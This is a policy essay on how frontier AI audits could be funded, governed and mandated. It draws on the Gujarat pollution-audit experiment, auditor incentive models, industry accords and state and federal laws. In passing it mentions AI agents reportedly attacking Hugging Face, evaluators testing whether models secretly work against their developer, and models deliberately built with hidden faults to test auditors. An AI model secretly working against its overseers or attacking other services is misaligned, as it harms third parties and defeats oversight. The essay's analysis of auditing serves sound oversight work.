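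Self-assessment is cheaper than using auditors, but it makes it easier for firms to comply only on paper. The Justice Department alleged that ILC Dover and a related company lacked required security plans for long periods between 2018 and 2024 and submitted inaccurate assessments. The companies settled for $13 million in November 2026, although the government did not allege a specific cyberattack. The size of the settlement should make other contractors more careful, but the settlement came more than eight years after the first alleged failures, and an AI system can cause a great deal of harm in that time.

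Even with outside assessment, vendors may still comply only on paper. As in the model of proxy compliance, a vendor may do just enough to meet the minimum procurement requirements. Davies criticised CMMC for relying too much on assessments at a single point in time. Because AI models change often, a contract could require the supplier to report major changes and pay for a new review when those changes affect the audit's conclusions.

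Some waivers are reasonable, for example when soldiers urgently need a system and no audited alternative exists. But if agencies grant them privately, suppliers will learn that a valuable enough product doesn't need an audit. A better rule would require agencies to name the official responsible, publish the reason where secrecy permits, and end each waiver on a fixed date. Firms could then judge from the record whether agencies actually enforce the audit requirement.

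The hardest problem is that the government depends on a handful of leading developers. An agency can't easily turn away the only company whose model does what it needs, especially if its staff already use that model every day. Software resellers are easier to turn away because there are many of them. The audit requirement is therefore likely to constrain smaller suppliers more than the most important developers.

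Agencies could gain bargaining power by acting together. In the earlier calculation, the large developer would have its whole product audited only if more than $85 million in government sales depended on it. Three agencies that each bought $30 million would be too small to persuade it separately, but a joint condition would put $90 million at stake. The agencies would also need to keep using a second supplier so that they could credibly threaten to stop buying from the first. This may mean paying for a slightly worse model for some work.

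### A middle course

Brundage and colleagues describe procurement as a potential middle ground between requiring audits across the industry and doing nothing. The buyer would specify the level of assurance, the risks the audit must cover, and the accreditation the auditor must hold. They also want governments to require frontier companies that sell to them to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. Insurers covering those risks might then ask for audits themselves.

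Buying only audited systems probably cannot fully address the risks from frontier AI, however strong the audit conditions are. Some developers sell nothing to government, and it is uncertain whether insurers, investors and business customers would demand audits from them instead. A developer that expects to fail an audit can also choose not to sell to government, so the condition may miss the firms that most need auditing.

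Brundage and colleagues also point out that an AI system can do harm without reaching an outside customer, for example if thieves steal a model that a company uses only for its own research. A buyer can get such a model audited only by asking for an audit of the whole company.

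## Who should pay auditors and set their standards?

Developers can probably pay for their own audits without corrupting them, as long as someone else chooses the auditor, sets the fee and rechecks some of the work. The best evidence comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in India, but it changed all three at once, so it can't show how much each one matters.

At present, a developer normally chooses its own auditor. The companies that signed the White House accord in September promised to hire external auditors, which seems to leave both the choice and the bill with them. A developer that dislikes a report can hire someone else next time, and auditors know this. An auditor without scruples would go easy on a client if:

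profit from keeping the client > chance of exposure × loss if exposed

Suppose the auditor in the invented example keeps 20% of its $2 million fee as profit and hopes to audit the developer every year for five years. The client is then worth $2 million in profit to the auditor. If exposure would cost the auditor $10 million in other business, it would write a false report unless it thought the chance of exposure was above 20%.

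Credit rating agencies face the same temptation. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business to lose. In 2008, New York's attorney general got rating agencies to agree to upfront payment. This makes it harder for a company to withhold the fee after a bad rating, but the company can still choose a different agency next time.

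### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court created the state's audit system in 1996. Every year, plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire an auditor, who visited three times, measured pollution and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. Regulators, auditors and plants all told researchers that the system produced unreliable information, despite rules that looked strict. Audit teams needed technical degrees and a new certificate every two years, and no audit firm could examine the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports.

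Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably skipping measurements. In *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, a report to one of the study's funders, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) add that many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their audit businesses because they couldn't make a profit on accurate reports.

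The researchers and the regulator tested a different system during 2009 and 2010. They randomly divided 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat into two groups:

| | Existing system (240 plants) | New system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool of money raised for the study |
| Fee per audit | Negotiated, about 24,000 rupees on average | Fixed at 45,000 rupees in the first year |
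| Repeat checks | None that affected the auditor | Engineering colleges remeasured a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000, 40,000 or 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on accuracy |

Late in the second year, the colleges also remeasured pollution at some plants in the existing system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with actual pollution levels. Under that system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, when 59% were, according to a research summary by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues.

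The new system reduced false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors could not explain the change.

The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system, a reduction given as 28% in the summary. The reduction was mostly in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the result. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

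The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Plants far above the limit made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. It warned the plant of closure or ordered its power cut off over 70% of the time when it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when readings were less than 50% above the limit. Honest audits therefore seem to have changed plants' behavior mainly where a bad report was likely to have serious consequences.

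A separate part of the study sent government inspectors to some plants more often, raising inspections from 1.4 to 3.1 a year. Citations more than doubled, but a preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution. The best estimate of the reduction was about half that for the new audit system. Both estimates were imprecise, so the comparison doesn't prove that better private audits work better than extra public inspections. It does suggest that more visits achieve little without costly penalties, which the extra inspections rarely produced.

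Gujarat officially adopted the audit reforms in January 2015. The researchers tentatively estimated that the reforms cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300. The benefit figure is based on pollution charges in other countries, and the report to the funder says the true net benefit could be zero.

### Did the source of the money matter?

The experiment can't separate the effects of the individual reforms because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that each reform depended on the others to work. If auditors had received higher fees without repeat checks, they could have kept the extra money or passed it back to the plant. If the regulator had added only repeat checks, auditors would still have wanted a reputation for leniency to win the next contract. Randomly assigning auditors to plants would have failed on its own if the fee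 didn't cover the cost of the measurements.

There is some separate evidence for two of the parts, the accuracy bonus and the repeat checks. When the bonus began in 2010, the pollution levels that auditors reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations. Other changes at the start of that year could have contributed, but reports from the old system showed no such jump. There are also tentative signs that auditors reported more accurately at plants in the old system after a recent repeat check. There is no comparable evidence for the source of payment.

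To isolate the effect of who pays, a regulator would have to assign every plant an auditor, set the same fixed fee for each audit and use the same repeat checks. Half the plants would pay the fee themselves, and a public fund would pay it for the rest. If reports were equally accurate in both halves, the source of the money would not matter much.

The researchers funded their pool with money raised for the study, but they recommended that a permanent pool charge the plants, apparently expecting that this wouldn't bias the audits. In theory, a plant that can't choose its auditor or change the fee can't use its payment to influence the result. The experiment therefore supports taking control of the audit away from the audited firm, but it provides little evidence on whether taxpayers should pay.

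Copying the system for AI would be harder. In Gujarat, a college could remeasure the same chimney or drain a week or two later, and the checks cost about $180 per plant per year. A repeat AI audit would take up the developer's staff time again and reveal its secrets to a second team. In the invented example, repeating one audit in five in full would add an average of $0.4 million in fees and $1.4 million in the developer's other costs. Having the second team rerun a sample of tests and review the first auditor's evidence would be cheaper, but the team would miss anything the first auditor never asked to see.

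### Should governments pay auditors to catch unsafe companies?

Gujarat's bonus rewarded auditors for being accurate, whether the plant was clean or dirty. Paying them for each violation they find sounds like a stronger incentive, but Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, show how it could fail. Their model assumes that AI companies must have an auditor and that the government can't directly tell good auditors from poor ones. It has three kinds of player:

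- The government decides how to pay auditors.
- Each auditor decides whether to invest in good tools and staff. An auditor that does so catches an unsafe company 60% of the time in the main example, but earns 1 unit less than one that doesn't. A poor auditor catches nobody.
- Each AI company sees how good its auditor is and then decides whether to take safety precautions. Skipping them lets it develop AI faster but risks a disaster. If the auditor catches it, it has to slow down to half the speed of a safe company.

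Over time, auditors and companies copy whichever strategies earn the most. Some companies may always be safe or always unsafe, but the most interesting ones behave safely only when they face a good auditor. This table applies the model's formulas to a government payment of 1.2 units:

| How companies behave | Flat payment: good / poor auditor | Payment for catching unsafe companies: good / poor | Payment withdrawn after a missed violation: good / poor |
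|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 0.2 / 1.2 | −1 / 0 | 0.2 / 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | 0.2 / 1.2 | −0.28 / 0 | −0.57 / 0 |
| Safe only with a good auditor | 0.2 / 1.2 | −1 / 0 | **0.2 / 0** |

A flat payment goes to every auditor, so low-quality auditors stay 1 unit ahead of good ones whatever companies do, and a larger payment wouldn't change that gap. A government that simply gives grants to audit firms could therefore end up with many that rarely find anything.

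A bounty for catching unsafe companies fails for a different reason. Once companies respond to the quality of the audit, a good auditor deters them from unsafe behavior and then has no violations to report. The auditor has paid for better tools but earns no bounty, so it stops investing, and companies notice and become unsafe again. Even a very large bounty would not help here, because a good auditor would never collect it.

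Bova and colleagues prefer what they call vigilant incentives. The government pays every auditor, but takes the money back if it discovers that the auditor missed unsafe behaviour. A good auditor whose clients behave safely keeps its payment, while a poor auditor whose clients take advantage of it loses everything. Good auditing is then worthwhile if:

payment > extra cost of good auditing / (1 − *d*²)

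Here *d* is the chance that a poor auditor catches an unsafe company. It is zero in the example, so any payment above 1 is enough. The system still isn't perfectly stable. If companies become safe out of habit, auditors can save money by auditing less carefully, and some companies may later start taking risks again.

The payment can also be too high. Bova and colleagues call it overregulation when auditors slow companies down even though society would gain more from faster progress than it would lose from the added risk. In the example, an auditor facing companies that never behave safely would invest only if the payment exceeded about 2.8. Above that level, auditors would go on catching and slowing companies they could not deter, even when the risk was low. A very high detection rate can cause the same problem by making companies too cautious.

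The basic model measures society's welfare by adding up the AI companies' results, so it leaves out harm to everyone else. When Bova and colleagues added large harms to outsiders, overregulation became much less of a concern and higher payments became easier to justify. The warning about overregulation therefore applies better to minor product faults than to AI that might help someone attack a hospital.

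The model also compares private auditors with a government that audits companies itself. The government deters more unsafe behaviour but overregulates much more, because the model assumes it never scales back. Private auditors scale back when investing in better tools isn't profitable. A real agency could set priorities and inspect low-risk companies less often, so this result is a weak argument against public auditing.

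A more practical difficulty with vigilant incentives is that somebody has to find out what the auditor missed. In the model, the government always does. If it discovered only half of the missed violations, a poor auditor would keep half of its payment on average, and the payment would have to be above 2 instead of 1 to make good auditing worthwhile. The government needs its own testers to improve those odds, so private audits wouldn't remove the need for public expertise.

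The published version of Bova et al. (2024) reports that the benefits weaken when the market has about 10 AI companies instead of 50, and frontier AI has even fewer leading developers. The model also depends on compulsory audits, because a company that could refuse an audit, or choose an auditor that finds nothing, would have little to fear from good auditors.

### Five ways to pay

The choice of who pays affects both the auditor's independence and the developer's willingness to have an audit. This table shows how high the enforcement probability, *q*, must be before the developer in the invented example accepts a voluntary audit, if nothing changes except who pays the $2 million fee:

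| Who pays the auditor | Who could put pressure on the auditor | *q* must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, under a private contract | The developer | 0.5 |
| The developer, through a fixed fee to an assigned auditor | The body that assigns auditors | 0.5 |
| All developers, through a compulsory levy | The body that runs the pool | 0.3 |
| Taxpayers | Ministers and the legislature | 0.3 |
| Donors | The donors, and the developer that controls access | 0.3 |

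A fixed user fee is the smallest change. The developer pays the same amount as before but can't negotiate the fee or choose the auditor. This should make auditors more honest, but it gives the developer no new reason to volunteer for an audit, and the auditor's honesty may make volunteering less attractive.

A levy lowers the required *q* as much as a fee subsidy would, because a developer must pay the levy even if it refuses the audit. If six developers each needed one $2 million audit a year, and the pool repeated one audit in five, the total bill would be $14.4 million, or $2.4 million each. An equal charge would be hard on smaller firms. A levy of 0.1% of sales would charge the large developer in the procurement example $3 million and the specialist supplier $60,000. But a compulsory levy normally needs a law, and a legislature willing to pass one might also require the audits.

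Public funding protects an auditor from pressure by the firms it audits, but it also lets politicians change the auditor's purpose, as happened to the American testing centre. Ministers would find it harder to redirect money from a levy paid directly to an independent auditor, though the legislature could still change the levy.

Donors can pay for work before anyone has agreed on standards, which suits a new field, but they have less money than governments. The $4.1 million that funders gave for research on hardware checks in 2024 would have bought at most four AAL-2 audits, at $1 million or more each. Donations also don't stop developers from choosing their reviewers. A nonprofit such as METR needs the developer's permission to see internal documents, so a developer could respond to an unwelcome review by inviting somebody else next time.

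*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) recommends a mix of public budgets and industry fees, and urges evaluators to disclose their clients and funding. Disclosure helps readers judge a report, but it doesn't reduce the auditor's dependence on whoever pays. If an auditor disclosed that 60% of its income came from one developer, readers would know about the conflict of interest but not whether it had affected the findings.

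### A body that developers fund

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a new American body to test the most powerful AI models. It would follow the example of FINRA, the private organisation that polices stockbrokers with industry money under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), it would work like this:

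1. Developers would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release.
2. The body would test them for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for deception.
3. Once the tests had proved effective, developers would have to pass them before releasing a frontier model in the United States, whether the model was American or foreign, open or closed.

Independent experts would hold most of the board's seats, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. SiliconANGLE reports that Hassabis also wants the private sector to supply most of the computing equipment and technical staff.

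Several technology executives, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, quickly supported the idea. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a similar plan for a body under the SEC. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, called this structure potentially reasonable and said that choosing the institution was never the hard part.

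Kahn writes that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the brokers who fund it. A former head of enforcement said some large firms found occasional fines cheaper than following the rules. FINRA can also label high-risk brokerages as restricted, but it labelled none in the first year, though a consulting firm that advises on securities lawsuits thought at least 13 deserved it. These criticisms don't prove that industry funding caused the leniency, and a tax-funded regulator can also be too gentle with powerful companies.

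Hassabis's plan would still improve on letting each developer hire its own tester. Like Gujarat's central pool, it could stop a single firm from rewarding a favourable report. However, the developers are few enough to coordinate, and they could pressure the body together. If six paid equal shares, one firm's withdrawal would cut the budget by a sixth. Compulsory fees, set several years in advance by the SEC or Congress, would reduce this risk.

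If developers lent the body staff and equipment, it could come to depend on them in subtler ways. A developer could delay a test by sending its computers late, and engineers on loan might later have to return to the company they had examined. The body could avoid much of this by collecting money and buying its own equipment. The board's independence would also depend on who appointed its members and whether those members owned shares in AI companies.

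The plan is mainly for evaluations and would not provide full audits. Thirty days might be enough for an AAL-1 audit, but not for anything stronger. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, called for independent audits of whether companies had met the new body's standards. He also wanted a precise plan for moving from voluntary to compulsory testing. Hassabis would make testing compulsory only if the tests proved effective, and the developers who fund the body could have an interest in delaying the judgement that they are.

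Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power from its first day to block a release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Such an agency would depend less on developers' goodwill, but it would need legislation and enough skilled staff to use its power sensibly.

### Which audits should public bodies do themselves?

Public bodies should conduct the audits when a mistake could badly hurt outsiders, the risks are poorly understood, checking is expensive and the evidence is secret. Stein and colleagues concluded this after studying nine auditing regimes, mainly in the United States, in industries such as aviation, telecommunications, finance and medical software.

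Stein and colleagues divide an audit into three steps: designing the tests, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only checks the auditors. When the stakes are lower, Stein and colleagues give more weight to which organisation already has the staff, skills and access to do the job efficiently.

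For AI, they recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms, under public oversight, could check company procedures and security and run tests that need only ordinary access to the model. Public bodies and private firms could belong to one pool, with auditors appointed from it according to their expertise.

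The small number of developers makes public auditing more practical, because an agency has fewer models to examine. The agency would still need far more people than the American centre can afford. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of employees. If 200 people cost $250,000 each per year, the payroll alone would be $50 million a year, five times the centre's allocation.

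The study describes how governments have divided the work but doesn't measure which arrangements caught more problems. Some of those divisions may owe more to history or lobbying than to good design. The study's advice still fits the other evidence. Vigilant incentives require a government that can discover what private auditors miss, and Gujarat used a separate group of institutions to check its auditors' work. A public institute could check private AI auditors by repeating a random sample of their tests, even if it lacked the staff to do every audit.

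### Who writes the standards?

Developers know the most about how their systems work, so a standard written without them may be impractical. But they also have an interest in a standard that they already meet. Hassabis's proposed body would face this problem both in designing the tests and in choosing the benchmarks that decide which models count as "frontier". A developer just above the threshold would benefit from raising it, while an established developer might welcome expensive requirements that a smaller rival couldn't afford.

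One way to limit industry control is to let developers advise on how to run a test but have people who don't work for them set the pass mark. The standards body could also publish drafts and explain which objections it accepted. Industry experts already write much of the content of Europe's AI standards, so limiting their control would also mean giving other groups enough money to take part, since a university or charity can't easily lend an employee to a committee for two years.

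Writing detailed standards too early could also let poor auditors gain official certification. If a standard lists the exact tests an auditor must run, a poor auditor like the one in Bova and colleagues' model can run them, find nothing and still comply. The auditor has no reason to look for new dangers, and developers can prepare their models for the listed tests.

A government can safely settle some parts of a standard sooner than others. It could require the auditor to have no other business with the developer, to see an agreed set of records and to say what it couldn't examine. These rules wouldn't go out of date when a new model appeared. The UK's decision to begin with a code of ethics and a skills framework follows similar logic.

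### Who can remove a bad auditor?

The power to remove auditors achieves little if nobody checks their work. Gujarat's regulator could cancel an auditor's certificate and void its reports on other plants, yet false reports were common. Officials thought the reports were too inaccurate to use, so they reviewed most of them only as a formality and had little evidence against any particular auditor.

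After 2002, a private nonprofit corporation took over deciding who could audit public companies in the United States, with power to investigate and fine auditors. Three former SEC chairmen also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but the law didn't require it. Companies still hire and pay their own auditors, which gives auditors a reason to keep their clients happy even though the corporation can punish them for bad work.

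An AI accreditor could test auditors directly. The report on Gujarat describes a theoretical proposal by Rahman in which a manager secretly adds $20 to a cash register to see whether the cashier reports it. Testing pollution auditors this way would have meant asking plants to pollute more. With AI, the accreditor could build a model with a hidden fault, keep it away from the public and ask auditors to examine it. An auditor that finds 60% of such faults would miss five in a row only about 1% of the time, so missing all five would suggest that an auditor's detection rate is lower than 60%. The faults would have to resemble real ones, or auditors would become good only at finding artificial ones.

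It would be safer for a public accreditor that publishes its reasons and offers a quick appeal to make the final decision on whether an auditor stays in the market. Developers and competing auditors should not make that decision, because both could use it to remove an auditor they disliked. The accreditor should also be separate from any body that sells audits or sets their fees, because such a body would have money at stake in the decision.

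The shortage of qualified auditors makes this harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, enough to assign them at random and still manage without a few. Bova et al. note that good technical audits of AI probably require experience with systems as large as the leading developers', so many candidates will have worked for a company they might later examine. Barring people from auditing a recent employer would protect independence but leave even fewer auditors.

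Suppose that only three firms are qualified and each audits two of the six leading developers. If the accreditor removes one firm, two developers will have no auditor until the other firms can hire more staff. Knowing this, the accreditor may overlook poor work. Public money to train more auditors would help, and so would a public institute that could take over an audit temporarily. Until there are spare auditors, the accreditor could suspend a firm from one kind of work, such as testing for cyber risks, and let it continue with the rest.

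## Should audits be voluntary, rewarded or mandatory?

Voluntary schemes attract developers that expect to gain from openness, and legal rewards attract those that fear lawsuits. Only a mandate reaches developers that don't want an auditor. But a mandate achieves little if firms can decide whether it applies to them, as employers in New York City can under a law on hiring software.

| Design | Who joins | Who stays out | What public money can add |
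|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Developers that want to reassure customers, investors or officials | Developers with few customers to reassure or with faults to hide | Evaluators who don't need the developers' money, though not access that a developer refuses |
| Rewarded with legal protection | Developers that expect costly lawsuits | Developers that expect few lawsuits or expect to fail the audit | Supervision, so that lenient auditors can't sell the protection |
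| Mandatory | Every developer the law covers, if the government enforces it | Small developers, and firms that can argue that the law doesn't cover them | Inspectors, and enough trained auditors by the start date |

### Promises made in September

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control:

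1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal and external reviewers.

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, so they will help write the criteria for their own audits. Because the third layer allows an "auditor or evaluator", a company could probably satisfy it with a few tests of one model.

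Progress was modest by early December. On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. An auditor who starts on time could spend the first month without agreed minimum standards to check against. The companies made a weaker promise about board oversight, saying only that they "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the end of January.

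Two of the six had promised more. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These "embedded evaluators" could follow a model's development and question the people building it, unlike testers who see only the finished model.

Anthropic had largely carried out its pledge by mid-October. It gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams (CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may ask it to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, and METR can tell readers what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal (UA.News' *Anthropic grants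 six METR researchers employee-level access*). Other evaluators get less access; the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, for example, works at a lower tier and needs permission to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The terms fall well short of employee-level access, as the newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out:

| Assessor | What it examines | Limits |
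|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; facts learned from staff need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof before publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward | One training run; a second assessment depends on further agreement |
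| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's work counts as a narrow audit, while Goodfire's looks more like consultancy. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety procedures, which was one of the main reasons for putting evaluators inside a company. OpenAI also approves individual team members in many cases and can choose which employees they interview, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

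Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. They may hold a grudge, but they worked closely with METR on its earlier investigation of OpenAI and know how the company handles such requests. OpenAI has described the agreements as a first phase and linked them to the accord in a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The agreements may well satisfy the accord, which shows how little it requires.

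Even Anthropic negotiated its terms privately. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to anonymous sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*).

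Government grants could help evaluators avoid such conflicts and stay longer. Three outside researchers spent six days on site investigating OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face. They delegated much of their reading to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers. With more money, they could have sent a larger team, but OpenAI would still have decided how long the team could stay. Grants also would not have brought in developers that had not signed the accord, such as Safe Superintelligence in the United States and DeepSeek in China.

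### An audit in exchange for legal protection

Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, proposed a stronger incentive in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It would protect certified developers from some lawsuits:

1. A government body licenses private organisations that have technical skill and are independent of the AI industry.
2. A developer can choose to have one of these organisations certify that it meets published standards for safety and security.
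3. If somebody then misuses the developer's model to harm a third party, the victim can't sue the developer for the damage.
4. The developer loses this protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if it stops meeting the standards.
5. The government can withdraw the licence of a certifier that neglects its work.

The developer in the invented example would join if the protection raised its liability gain from $1 million to more than $4 million. Suppose it expects to lose $8 million in lawsuits over misuse. Ball's plan would remove that loss, raising the developer's total gains to $13 million. That exceeds its costs of $9 million, so it would join.

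The plan costs taxpayers little, since they pay only for the licensing body. Victims of misuse bear most of the cost, because they lose the chance of compensation from the developer. The plan appeals most to developers whose models criminals misuse most often, because they have the most lawsuits to avoid. That is useful if certifiers are strict, but if certifiers compete for clients by being lenient, the riskiest developers could buy protection from lawsuits without becoming safer.

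California has adopted a much weaker version through two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. From January 2029, according to Mondaq, AB 1405 will require anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law to register with the state's Government Operations Agency. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier, in which the agency can designate an auditor as an independent verification organisation (IVO).

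To register, an auditor mainly has to submit information, such as its qualifications and procedures. A registered auditor may not review its own earlier work, and it can't assign anyone who was materially responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Its report must describe the limits of the audit and how the company should fix any faults. To become an IVO, an auditor must also demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks. IVOs report each year on their methods and on any funding that could affect their independence.

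Neither law requires a developer to get an audit. If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, an audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Courts have not yet interpreted this phrase, and an audit could presumably still count against a developer that ignored its findings.

For the developer that expects to lose $8 million, an audit under SB 813 would have to cut that loss by more than half to be worthwhile. That is a lot to expect from evidence that a court may weigh against much else. SB 813 may attract firms that have already done much of the work, because it lets developers reuse earlier audits that meet substantially similar requirements. In that case, its main effect would be to reward existing audits, not to produce new ones.

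Newsom soon began considering measures beyond this approach. On 18 September, he ordered the agency to publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and to complete key work on the registry by 1 December 2027 (Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*). He also asked experts whether the state should require auditors inside AI laboratories and a way to shut down dangerous models. Two years earlier, he had vetoed SB 1047, which included a shutdown requirement (CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*).

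The experts' report, released on 18 November, recommends requiring companies to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, against baseline standards set by the state (Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026)). California would license IVOs and could revoke their licences, and officials might assign auditors to companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The legislature would still have to pass these proposals.

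The experts also suggest a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, to fund a public computing service called CalCompute. Companies would have to pay it if audits were mandatory, but while audits remain voluntary, it would make them slightly less attractive. A 10% surcharge would add $200,000 to the invented developer's $2 million fee. The money would support wider access to computing instead of more auditors.

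### Mandates in Illinois and Congress

Illinois has gone further than California. In July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires large developers of frontier models to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The act also sets rules for auditors' access, record-keeping and publishing results, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Developers must also publish and update a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which gives auditors written promises to check.

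The long lead time lets auditors hire and developers prepare, but it also gives opponents time to seek a delay or a federal law that replaces the state's. Virginia may add to the supply of auditors, since its legislature has asked a commission to recommend how to license them.

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that House members introduced on 23 July. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reports that its sponsors drew it from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. The bill sets duties according to developer size and includes independent audits, risk assessments and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

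The auditors would have to decide whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill doesn't require a particular testing method. According to Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this model, the government would license competing verifiers and could revoke a licence if a verifier's work failed in practice. Fathom still wants the government to have more power to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is close.

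OpenAI supports the bill's audit requirement but hasn't endorsed the whole bill (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). A developer that already pays for outside assessments has a commercial reason to support a mandate, because it would impose similar costs on rivals. OpenAI may also prefer one national rule to several state rules.

The bill's promise of uniform national standards makes the future of Illinois's audit rule uncertain. Developers have less reason to prepare for that rule if they think Congress will soon replace it with another. The White House's preference for self-policing makes a strong federal mandate less likely in the near future. The Super Intelligence Force, an interagency group that Trump created in October, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027, according to Crowell &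 Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Developers may wait for that report before deciding what to expect.

### New York's hiring law

An audit requirement can exist for years without producing many audits. New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law requires employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote to have an independent auditor check the tools for racial and gender bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell job applicants about the tools.

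The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

If a tool selects 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.6. A common rule of thumb in American employment law treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but doesn't stop them from using a tool with a low one.

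In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, or fewer than 5%, and notices from 13.

The low figures don't prove that the other employers broke the law. The law covers only tools that largely replace or heavily influence a human decision, and each employer decides whether its own tool does so. An employer with no report might not use such a tool, might have wrongly decided that the law didn't apply, or might be ignoring it. An outsider can't tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

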